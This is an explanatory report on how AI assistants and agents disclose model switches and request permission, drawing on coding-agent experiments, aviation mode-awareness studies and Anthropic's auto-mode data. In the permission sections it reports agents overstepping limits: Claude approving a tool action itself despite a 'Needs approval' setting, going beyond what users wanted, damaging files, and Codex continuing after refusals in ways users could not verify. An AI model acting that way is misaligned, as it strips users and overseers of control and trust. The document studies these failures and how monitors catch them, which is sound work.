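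Stronger models solved more tasks when they started over than when they continued a weaker model's work, which is surprising because users would normally welcome the switch. Opus solved only 69% of the tasks it took over from Haiku, at an average cost of $1.61 per task. Restarting with Opus would have solved 79% for $0.90, including what Haiku had already spent. With the GPT pair, restarting cost more than continuing ($0.51 against $0.36) but solved 84% instead of 68%. A user who knew about the switch could therefore improve the chance of success by restarting the task.

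Part of the problem was the record that the new model inherited. When Ganz and colleagues deleted it and kept only the edited files, success after an escalation to a stronger model rose by 3.1 percentage points for Claude (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.0) and 12.2 points for GPT (9.2 to 15.4), so a weaker model's notes seem to hinder a stronger one. After a switch from a stronger model to a weaker one, deleting the record lowered success by 4.7 points for Claude and 5.6 for GPT, which suggests that the stronger model's notes help.

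Safety fallbacks and usage limits usually move work from a stronger model to a weaker one. Compared with keeping the stronger model, this kind of switch raised the share of failed tasks from 24% to 34% for Claude and from 14% to 19% for GPT, so a user who keeps checking at the old rate will check too little. The harm depends on which models are involved. Haiku is much weaker than Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.8 did almost as well as Fable 5 on command-line tasks, so a fallback from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 should usually do less harm.

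How much of the gap escalation recovers also depends on the task. In 535 conversations where the requirements arrived a piece at a time, escalating to Opus recovered 86% of the gap, probably because the stronger model was responding when the last requirement arrived. On 200 hard web-search questions, escalating to Sol recovered 96%, although restarting would have been cheaper. The finding that escalation recovers less than half of the gap therefore applies only to the coding tasks.

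The results also call for caution because the researchers ran each coding task only once per configuration and fixed the switch points in advance, whereas people tend to switch to a stronger model when the weaker one is stuck. No users took part, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a notice helps anyone. In the one test of disclosure, the researchers told the new model that a different model had done the earlier work. Success rose only from 69.3% to 70.5%, so telling the next model is no substitute for fixing the handoff or telling the user.

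### The Seamful XAI method

*Seamful XAI* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that designers of explainable AI (XAI) can use before release to find out which handoffs matter. It defines a seam as a mismatch between what designers assumed and what happens when people use the system, which is broader than a join between two models.

The main example is a bank's lending software that rejects a good customer with four active loans. The software still applies a limit of three, but a rule change has raised it to five. The loan officer sees an explanation of how the software weighed the application, and nothing in it looks wrong. If the officer knew the software was using an outdated limit, they could ask for a manual review.

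The method has three steps, which the bookkeeper's case can illustrate.

1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The team asks what could go wrong, and for whom, including users who are less experienced than the ideal one. In the bookkeeper's case, the assistant asks a supplier to return money that the firm really owed.

2. **Trace it to seams.** The team now asks what it could do to *make* the breakdown happen, a trick borrowed from failure analysis in fields such as nuclear engineering. One answer is to give invoices with bank details to a smaller model and keep the usual name on the screen. The team looks for such causes at six stages: data collection, training, testing, the data people put in, the use they make of the output, and later updates. It then writes each seam as an expectation and a reality. Here, the bookkeeper expects the chosen model to read every invoice, but a smaller one reads those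 with bank details.

3. **Decide what to reveal.** A seam stays on the list if it serves at least one of three purposes: it helps the user act on the output, gives them grounds to reject it, or helps them adapt it to another use. Otherwise the team can hide it. The smaller model passes, because the bookkeeper could check those invoices by hand. If too many seams pass, the team can rank them by how many purposes each one serves.

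Ehsan and colleagues tried the method with 43 people, including data scientists, designers, product managers, researchers and five loan officers. Each worked through the lending example in a video session of about an hour, starting from sample breakdowns and seams. Only one already knew anything about seamful design. Together they wrote 85 seams and chose to reveal 47, of which 35 concerned the system in use rather than its data collection, training or testing. Over-reliance on the AI was the breakdown they picked most often (17 times).

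Participants liked the exercise, especially playing the villain. They also valued the last step, which they thought would prevent "seam bloat", where designers overwhelm the user with too many seams. But this was probably an easy test of that step, because each person wrote two seams on average and kept one. A team with a full inventory of handoffs might start with fifty.

The study did not measure whether loan officers who saw the chosen seams caught more wrong decisions, or wrongly rejected more correct ones, than officers who didn't. Ehsan and colleagues call their findings formative and leave the effect on users to later work. So the method is a sensible way to produce candidate seams, but a designer still has to test them.

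### A rule for choosing

The coding experiments show that a handoff can change the quality of the work, and the last step of Seamful XAI is to ask whether the user can do anything with the information. Together they suggest that an interface should show a handoff when it changes capability, behaviour, data access or responsibility, and the user could act on it.

Capability is how often the system gets this kind of task right. A change in behaviour might be a stricter policy on what to refuse. Data access covers who can read the user's material and which files or accounts the system can reach. Responsibility changes when a different person or system is supposed to catch mistakes.

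Only some of the handoffs that pass this test need a pop-up. A pop-up makes sense when the user has to decide before the work continues, because afterwards the choice will be gone or much harder to make. A label that stays beside the answer or task suits information that affects how someone should read the result. Everything else can go in a log, which should also record the handoffs shown in pop-ups and labels.

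| Handoff | What changes | What the user could do | Where to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage moves a request to the same model on equivalent servers | Nothing the user relies on | Nothing useful | Log |
| A safety filter moves a chat to a weaker model | Capability and perhaps behaviour | Check the answers more closely, or switch back | Standing label on each answer |
| A checking model approves emails that the user used to approve | Responsibility | Read the emails, or take the approvals back | Standing label on each email |
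| A usage limit replaces the model halfway through a long coding job | Capability | Wait for the allowance to reset, or pay for more | Interrupting notice |
| An agent is about to send invoices to another company's service | Data access | Refuse, or remove the bank details first | Interrupting notice |

Small changes in the facts can change how a handoff in the table should be shown. If the backup servers are in another country, a firm with legal limits on where its data may go needs to know before the request leaves. The safety filter's switch to a weaker model gets only a label because a chat user reads each answer anyway. In a long job that nobody is watching, the same switch would justify an interruption, since the weaker model might work for hours before anyone saw the label.

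The emails are the hardest case. Interrupting the bookkeeper for each one would bring back the work the checking model was supposed to save, but a label is useless once the email has gone out, so each email needs a delay before sending.

Whatever its form, the message should make clear what people can do next. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) studied a research assistant built on World Bank reports. When the reports can't support an answer, the assistant declines, gives a short reason and suggests another way to ask. Users' accounts indicated that these refusals made the tool's limits clearer. This evidence is about understanding, and it comes from refusals rather than switches between models, but "a smaller model is answering because your file contains bank details" has the same advantage over "model changed".

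Taken literally, the rule's phrase "could act on it" excludes almost nothing, because a user can always read an answer twice. The action has to be worth the effort, which depends on how much difference the handoff makes. One participant in the Seamful XAI study asked for a figure showing how much each seam affects the AI's decisions. A company can get a comparable figure by running the same tasks with and without the handoff, as Ganz and colleagues did. If failures rise only from 1% to 1.1%, recording the handoff in the log is enough.

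A company could also abuse the phrase by removing every control and then claiming that users have no use for the information. ChatGPT subscribers couldn't turn off the safety router, but they could have checked the answers or asked their questions elsewhere, so the rule would have required a label.

This choice can also involve a conflict of interest, because the team that saves money by routing requests to cheap models may be the one that decides whether to tell users. Participants in the Seamful XAI study expected product teams and ethics teams to clash over which seams to reveal, and wanted them to agree on goals first. Recording why each hidden handoff failed the test would also help auditors challenge the decision to hide it.

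### What notices cost

Suppose a firm's staff see 1,000 handoff notices a month and spend two seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total. If ten of the notices each save someone an hour of rework, they save ten hours, about 18 times as long as the staff spent on all the notices. With these numbers, the firm should show every notice, even though 99% of them are useless.

The two seconds are doing a lot of work in that calculation. They cover reading the notice but not finding one's place again afterwards. The notices break even at 36 seconds each, and if an interruption really costs a minute, 1,000 of them take almost 17 hours to save ten. People may also stop reading. If habit makes them miss nine of the ten useful notices, the firm saves one hour instead of ten. (Whether people see a label at all is a separate problem.)

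Suppose the firm applies the rule and shows only 50 notices, including nine of the ten useful ones. Even at a minute each, they take 50 minutes and save nine hours. The firm loses the hour that the omitted useful notice would have saved, but it can look for that notice in the log.

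## Designing a status label or notice that people see

The firm that cut its notices from 1,000 to 50 a month still needs its staff to see the remaining 50. The fullest evidence on whether people notice a displayed change comes from airliner cockpits, where the automation changes what it is doing many times in a flight and shows the pilots each change on a screen. Pilots miss many of these changes, and often look straight at one without realising what it means.

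### How an autopilot changes mode

A modern autopilot has many modes, each with a different rule for controlling the aircraft. In one mode it holds an altitude, in another it descends at a set rate, and in a third it follows a route the pilots typed in. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, has its own modes.

Pilots select some modes by pressing buttons, but the automation also changes modes by itself. When an aircraft climbing to 10,000 feet reaches that altitude, the autopilot changes from climbing to holding altitude. Other changes protect the aircraft. If the pilot of a Boeing 737-300 requests too steep a climb, the autopilot stops following the requested climb rate and enters a mode that maintains a safe airspeed.

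The cockpit displays the active modes as short labels, such as "VNAV ALT" or "HOLD", usually along the top of the main flight display. The buttons are on a different panel. *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), a Boeing presentation, lists this separation as a concern because a pilot can press a button and never look at the label that shows what the automation did in response.

### What pilots see and what they understand

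*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) draws on surveys, incident reports and simulator experiments to describe how crews discover that an aircraft is not doing what they expected. Crews generally found out from the aircraft's behaviour, for example when it flew past the point where it should have started to descend, and rarely from the displays, which would have given them more time. Surprises were most likely when the automation acted without a command just beforehand, gave weak feedback, and worked in ways the pilots did not fully understand.

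In one of the experiments behind this account, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated Boeing 737-300 from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Most handled the routine tasks well. But when asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, 16 of the 20 left out disconnecting the autothrottle, which would have pushed the throttles forward again. Later the experimenters cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice (the experimenters did not time this precisely), although they were looking at that display. People might similarly miss a fallback that an assistant signals only by removing a "Pro" badge.

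In a study published in 2007, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens then recorded where pilots looked. According to Mumaw's presentation, the participants were ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, all of whom flew only the Boeing 747-400. Each flew a one-hour simulation with an experimenter in the other seat.

*Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024) reports that 20 pilots spent an average of 2.5% of the time looking at the mode labels. Their glances at the labels lasted 0.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.6 seconds for other parts of the same display. Three times during the flight, the experimenters displayed a label that made no sense at that point. Each time, 10 to 12 of the pilots looked at it, but only one pilot noticed that it was wrong, and only once.

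This test was a little unfair, because the false labels did not change how the aircraft flew. Pilots who checked the altitude and airspeed would have found nothing wrong. But the same flight included a mode change that did affect how the aircraft flew. When the pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the autopilot went into VNAV ALT, a mode that does not start the descent unless the pilot takes an extra step. *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* (Mumaw and Billman, 2023) reports that only four of the 20 pilots had the right mode in time. Of the other 16, nine had looked at the words "VNAV ALT" and done nothing. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised.

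We can use these numbers to estimate roughly how much a brighter label could have helped. Seven of the 16 apparently never looked at the label, so making it more visible might have alerted them. If the four successful pilots also looked at it, then 13 pilots saw it and four of them (31%) acted correctly. At that rate, a label that all 20 pilots saw would have produced about six correct responses instead of four. The nine who looked and did nothing needed to know that the aircraft was not going to descend.

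In other experiments in Sarter's review, pilots paid somewhat more attention to mode labels. Björklund and colleagues (2006) studied 12 professional pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London, during which the modes changed 418 times. The pilots looked at the label within ten seconds after 47% of the changes, took between ten and 20 seconds after another 13%, and never looked after about 40%. It made no significant difference whether the pilot or the automation had changed the mode. In another study, at least one of the two pilots was looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight. These experiments were small and used different simulators, so the 2.5% figure does not hold in general.

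Experimenters interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots during simulated flights and asked what the instruments had shown. The pilots remembered altitude and airspeed accurately and knew whether a mode was engaged, but they could not recall which one.

Pilots have good reason to concentrate on altitude and airspeed, because these show what the aircraft is doing and a wrong mode usually affects them eventually. People who use an AI assistant have a weaker check, because a bad answer can look much like a good one.

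### Two mode accidents

Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, crashed while approaching Strasbourg on January 20, 1992. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111*, an accident summary from the US aviation regulator, says the crew's recorded conversation indicated that they intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. The autopilot had instead received a command to descend at 3,300 feet per minute. Pilots could set the A320's descent as an angle or a vertical speed, and switched between the two with a push-button. A pilot who dialled in "33" for 3.3 degrees in vertical speed mode would have commanded 3,300 feet per minute.

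In its *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), France's Commission of Investigation considered several explanations, including a very improbable fault in the control panel. It thought confusion between the two modes was probable but never established this conclusively.

In every explanation that the Commission of Investigation retained, the crew missed both a label and the signs in the aircraft's behaviour that pilots normally rely on. The aircraft was descending at four times the reference rate, its nose was abnormally low and its speed was increasing. The investigators found shortcomings in the crew's performance, but in a passage that the Aviation Safety Network reproduces, they added that the design of the autopilot's vertical mode controls could have contributed.

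Designers can easily recreate the problem of one setting with two meanings in an AI assistant. In ChatGPT, "Medium" can mean GPT-6 Sol or, for someone who has used up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance, the older GPT-5.6 Thinking. If a label showed only the effort level, the user would have to work out which model they were using.

The 2013 crash of Asiana Flight 214, a Boeing 777, at San Francisco shows how a correct label can fail. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report*, the pilot wanted to descend faster but selected a mode that started a climb, because the aircraft was below the altitude set on the autopilot. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noted the change, and they later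 told investigators that they had expected the autothrottle to maintain the approach speed.

The pilots had to remember how the "HOLD" mode worked to know what the label meant for their speed. "No automatic speed control" would have been harder to misunderstand, although they would still have had to look at it.

A better label might not have prevented the accident, because much else went wrong. The NTSB also blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to monitor airspeed and waiting too long to abandon the landing. One contributing factor it listed was the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's documentation described inadequately. The NTSB's *Operational Factors* presentation describes an airline policy of using automation as much as possible and an experienced pilot who lacked critical flying skills. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots switched off system that might have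 averted crash* (2014) reports that the board also found the instructor's supervision inadequate.

### Cars, Airbus and Boeing

Drivers can make a similar mistake, such as believing the car is steering itself when it is only holding its speed. The Tesla crashes that Kahn and colleagues describe involve a related problem, in which drivers know the assistance is on but overestimate what it can do. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role. Even Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, wrote after a test drive that he had missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls.

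In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the visual alerts more prominent. Regulators opened an investigation into the update four months later, and the update's effect was still unclear in November 2024. Because the update also made other changes, even a fall in crashes would not show that the more prominent alerts were responsible.

Kahn and colleagues also cite a study more directly relevant to fallbacks, which found that drivers who first used a more capable automated system tended to trust other systems just as much, even when those might be less capable. Someone who has spent a month with a strong model may do the same after a switch to a weaker one. A label that gives only the new model's name won't correct this unless the user knows how the models compare.

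The same report compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing. Airbus uses hard limits, which block control inputs that would take the aircraft outside its safe range. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but let them continue. Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently better and that both depend on the manufacturer applying them consistently and explaining them to pilots. They cite the 737 MAX, whose new flight-control software Boeing had not explained well to pilots.

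This comparison of two companies' histories cannot isolate the effect of any one design choice, but its advice about consistency is still sensible for notices. If an assistant displays a notice for safety fallbacks but not for usage limits, people will learn to assume that no switch has happened unless they see a notice, and they will be wrong whenever they reach a limit. Cursor's users faced this problem when Editor Mode displayed a switch and Agent Mode did not.

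The report's Airbus example shows what can happen when a system displays too much at once. In 2009, ice on parts of Air France Flight 447 caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then faced so many alerts that they struggled to recognise what was happening, even with a stall warning sounding, and the aircraft crashed into the Atlantic. If an AI agent reaches a usage limit, moves to a weaker model and loses access to a file at the same moment, it should combine these changes in one notice, with the most important first.

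### Where to put a label and how long to keep it

Applying the cockpit findings to AI assistants is an inference. Assistant users might notice less than pilots, because airlines train pilots to read mode labels and most assistant users have no such training. They might also notice more, because a pilot has dozens of instruments to watch and someone reading an answer may have only one window. The cockpit percentages therefore cannot predict how many chatbot users will notice a model change, and are more useful for identifying ways a label can fail.

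The safest choice for an important handoff is probably to combine a brief signal that draws attention to the change with a label that stays for as long as the change matters. If the labels in Björklund's experiment had disappeared after ten seconds, the pilots would have missed at least 53% of the changes instead of about 40%. Someone away from the screen would also miss a five-second pop-up. But a lasting label isn't enough by itself, because pilots overlook cockpit mode labels even though they stay on display. In a chat, keeping the label visible means leaving it on every affected answer, as Claude's apps do.

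The label should also be close to the work, and putting it on the same screen may not be enough. In the 2007 study, the mode labels were on the display that pilots used for altitude and airspeed, yet pilots spent only 2.5% of their time looking at them. It is better to put the label inside something the person has to read to do the job. For the bookkeeper, this could be the line above the list of duplicate payments, or the space next to "€4,200" in the approval prompt. The model menu at the top of the window is a poor choice because people mostly look there when they want to change models. If the bookkeeper exports the list to a spreadsheet, the export should include the label as a column.

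### Colour, sound and vibration

In *Multimodal Communication In Support of Coordinative Functions in Human-Machine Teams*, Sarter describes two simulator experiments on ways to attract a pilot's attention. Instructor pilots had to detect unexpected mode changes while flying the aircraft and watching for other events, such as nearby traffic. Some had only the standard mode labels. Others had more conspicuous labels, a strip across the bottom of both monitors, or a device that vibrated on the wrist.

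The new visual signals and the vibration all significantly improved detection without worsening performance on the other tasks. Pilots who felt the vibration detected nearly every change even when they were busy, while those with the visual signals still missed many. In a follow-up experiment, people detected visual signals less well against a moving background of similar colours, which partly explains the difference.

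People are likely to miss a small gray label next to an answer that appears word by word in gray text. Designers could show the label before the text begins, in a color they use for nothing else. The label also needs words, because some people cannot tell the colors apart.

Pilots could also tell what kind of change a signal referred to. They misidentified only one of 576 changes signalled by colour, and seven of 168 signalled by vibration on the inner or outer wrist. But they had only two kinds of change to distinguish, so these results don't show that users could learn a different colour or vibration for each of ten handoffs.

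Sound and vibration make the most sense when a person is not looking at the screen. A phone could buzz when a long coding job moves to a weaker model. In an ordinary chat, a buzz for every such switch would soon annoy people, and people stop responding to frequent alerts. Sarter also notes that people who expect a signal through one sense are worse at detecting it through another, so a company that uses vibration for urgent changes should use it for all of them.

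### Writing the notice

The pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and did nothing are the best argument for including the consequence of a change as well as the new state. Cockpit labels have room for only a few characters, but an assistant has room for a sentence. Suppose it displays this notice when the bookkeeper's request goes to a smaller model:

> Model switched for this request.

The notice is accurate, but the bookkeeper can't tell from it whether the new model is better or worse, or what to do about it. A more useful version would include what changed, why, what the change affects and how to reverse it:

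> **A smaller model is checking these invoices and may miss notes after page one.** A safety check blocked your usual model because the files contain bank details. Read the later pages before asking a supplier for money. To use your usual model, remove the bank details and start again.

The first sentence states both the change and its effect because some people will read no further. The reason comes next because, without it, the bookkeeper might mistake the switch for a software fault, as two Cursor users did, and would not know what to remove from the files. The notice recommends starting again because that worked better in the coding experiments by Ganz and colleagues. The company would have to test whether this is also true of invoices.

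The company would also have to test the warning about later pages by giving both models the same invoices. If the smaller model misses notes no more often than the usual one, the warning is false and the company should remove it. If nobody has run the test, the company could write "We have not tested this model on invoices" instead, which is less helpful but honest.

The strength of the wording should match the result. Sarter describes alarms that indicated whether a failure was possible, probable or certain. When operators were busy, these worked better than on-or-off alarms at helping them decide whether to interrupt their work. By the same logic, "may miss notes" and "often misses notes" should correspond to different error rates, and the company should not use the stronger phrase just to get attention.

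The full notice has to appear before the agent sends any emails. Next to each of the eleven payments, a shorter label can remain:

> Smaller model: check later pages

Selecting this label should open the full notice. If the bookkeeper removes the bank details and runs the check again with the usual model, the new results don't need the label, but the old ones should keep it.

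## Deciding when the system should stop and ask

An approval prompt stops the work until the bookkeeper clicks a button, whereas a notice lets the work continue while the bookkeeper reads it. The prompt gives the bookkeeper a real chance to prevent a mistake, but it takes time even when nothing is wrong, and people who face many prompts start answering without reading.

An assistant can ask before every action, ask once about its plan, ask only about risky actions, or never ask. For the bookkeeper's request, the options compare as follows:

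| When the assistant asks | Prompts | Chance to stop the mistaken €4,200 email |
|---|---|---|
| Before every action | More than 400, mostly to open invoices | Yes, after hundreds of harmless prompts |
| At the plan | One | No |
| Only for risky actions | One, if €4,200 counts as risky | Yes |
| Never | None | No |

Approving the plan doesn't help here because the plan is fine. The mistake came later, while the smaller model was carrying it out.

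Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI and found that users often had to choose between constant prompts and automatic review that they could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, even when a user set a tool to "Needs approval", a model sometimes approved an action itself without notifying the user. In one case it allowed Claude to create an email draft. A draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting would reasonably believe that the tool would do nothing without their approval.

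### Asking partway through a task

A system can also ask at some points during a task, instead of at every step or only at the end. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) treats the timing of these checks as a scheduling problem. Checking now takes a little time, but a user who waits may have to search back for the first mistake, explain it to the agent and wait while the agent redoes everything that followed.

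The chance that all the work since the last check is right is the product of each step's chance of being right. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, all ten steps succeed in 60% of runs. A check after step five would find the 23% of runs that have gone wrong, before the agent builds five more steps on the mistake. The algorithm works backwards from the final step to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected time.

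In an experiment with a simulated agent, 39 of 48 participants preferred these scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with them. But the model assumes that a person who checks will recognise a mistake, and in a preliminary study by Zhou and colleagues, participants missed an existing error in five of 40 trials. The model also assumes that the agent can redo a faulty step, which is possible when editing an image but not after sending an email. The schedule can therefore save time on reversible work, but it is a poor way to decide when an agent should ask before spending money.

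### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most detailed data on approval prompts comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask users before every file edit and shell command (an instruction typed to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. It attributed this to approval fatigue and introduced "auto mode", in which a model checks actions in place of the user.

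In August Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. Many users had also found ways to avoid being asked. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow some shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Without automatic review, those users would realistically have had very little review.

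The 39% figure suggests that people engage more with an occasional question about what they want than with a stream of questions about commands. It doesn't prove that they are good at finding faults in plans, since they may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. People may also have still been reading the commands when they approved 97% of them, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if one command in a thousand were dangerous.

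To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). The automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%).

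Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused only six that the check allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked** | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| **Check allowed** | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than the check alone, but 76 points more than the person alone.

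The person's contribution is small partly because people and the check tended to miss the same commands. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the check blocked, but only six (5.2%) of the 116 it missed. If their refusals had been spread evenly across both groups, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. Both probably missed some commands because they appeared harmless, which is a problem for any system that relies on a person to catch a model's mistakes.

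People also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, although people who clicked through 50 prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start. Fatigue within a session can't explain the whole result, because people missed about five in six dangerous commands even early on.

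### Does this mean people can't review an agent's actions?

The testers worked in a test environment and had no project of their own to lose, so they might have read less carefully than someone whose own database was at risk. But they also knew somebody was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The experiment can't show which effect was larger.

It also tested people with only one prompt design, Claude Code's own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) suggests why the design could matter. It examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt had been uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt may name a script without showing its contents.

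People did much better with plainer prompts in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none with a software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass. Each prompt described the action in everyday words, including any recipient or amount. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

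Even 59.6% may be too low, because 30 of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan counted that call as overreach, but many travellers would welcome it. Without that item, the group blocked 68% of the unrequested actions.

We can't attribute the whole gap between 13.6% and 59.6% to wording. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts, had nothing to do but supervise, and saw a set in which more than a third of the prompts should have been refused. A lounge pass is also easier to judge than a shell command. But the comparison shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

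The results from Yan's other two groups are less encouraging. In one, a model reviewed every action first and passed ten of the 18 to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People still approved the unrequested actions 46% of the time. Cutting the prompts from 18 to ten did not improve their decisions, at least in a session that lasted about 11 minutes. In the other group, people set their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which only postponed those decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and so blocked only about 40% of all unrequested actions. All three groups felt equally in control.

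Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Using a model as the grader, it found a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, and people may well choose manual approval *because* the work is risky; Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends it for "sensitive work".

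The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. Suppose the safety systems flag 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison is weak evidence.

The check may also do worse elsewhere than it did on the planted commands. In March it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation that used deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

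Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it was justifying its own default and sells an agent that is more useful when it can run for hours without interruption. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe, but pointed out that the check still misses 11% and asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (those customers rely on). In its March article, it conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action.

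The experiment is still good evidence against using routine prompts to approve commands as a main safeguard. Even if testers working on their own projects had caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would have missed more than half. The experiment is much weaker evidence against asking people at all, because it didn't test rare, plainly worded prompts about something the person knows well.

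In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans, although the August data covered only Claude Code. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 12 interactive Claude Code sessions started in auto mode on every plan, though the configuration for US health privacy rules still started in manual mode.

### What false alarms cost

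According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. Most other actions go to a fast filter that answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again, reasoning about it before deciding.

On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees, the fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second look cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of the 52 overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%.

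Because dangerous actions are rare, even a false alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocked actions are harmless. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous and the check catches 89% of those. In 100,000 actions, it would stop 89 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones, so more than four in five blocks would be false alarms. If each block produced a prompt, users would soon learn that the right answer was usually "allow".

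Auto mode avoids this by returning the refusal to the agent, which then looks for another way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. Claude Code asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This is sensible, although the 0.4% figure dates from March and comes from an earlier version of the check. In August, Anthropic published no false alarm rate for either the check or the testers, so its experiment gives only one of the two numbers needed to judge a reviewer.

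Letting the agent find another way after a refusal can leave the user unsure whether it respected that refusal. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*. One had refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. A user in auto mode may not even know that there was a refusal, so the interface should list blocked actions and what the agent did instead.

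### What people stop seeing

Permission prompts were a poor safeguard in Anthropic's experiment, but they did show people what the agent was doing. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed found individual permission messages easy to understand, but after bypassing them was no longer sure what the agent was doing. In the accompanying survey, 57.9% of the 107 people who answered the questions on permissions wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity.

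Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Someone who used to see a prompt every two minutes might now see one every 18. The longer gap lets them do other work, as intended, but they also lose track of which files Claude has opened and which approach it has taken.

When the model that checks actions blocks three in a row, the system asks a person to judge the last one, and that person may have seen nothing for an hour. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants, where operators had to take over at a difficult moment with little information. A prompt that follows a long silence should include a short summary of what has happened since the last prompt. The full record should go in the trace, where the person can review the finished work.

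### Security warnings and hospital alerts

Long before AI agents, security researchers found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. Salerno and colleagues cite this research and found similar behaviour among users of coding agents. Of the people they surveyed, 47.7% believed they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and "after that, I stopped caring". In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts.

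Hospitals have the same problem with software that warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions. Overriding one of these alerts means prescribing the drug anyway, so it is the equivalent of clicking "allow" on an agent's prompt. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, a recent review, reports that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%.

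Many overrides are correct, so these rates are less alarming than they look. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts that one hospital's software had classed as very severe. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. The software often lacked facts about the patient that the doctor had, such as heart test results. One combination of blood thinners set off half of the alerts.

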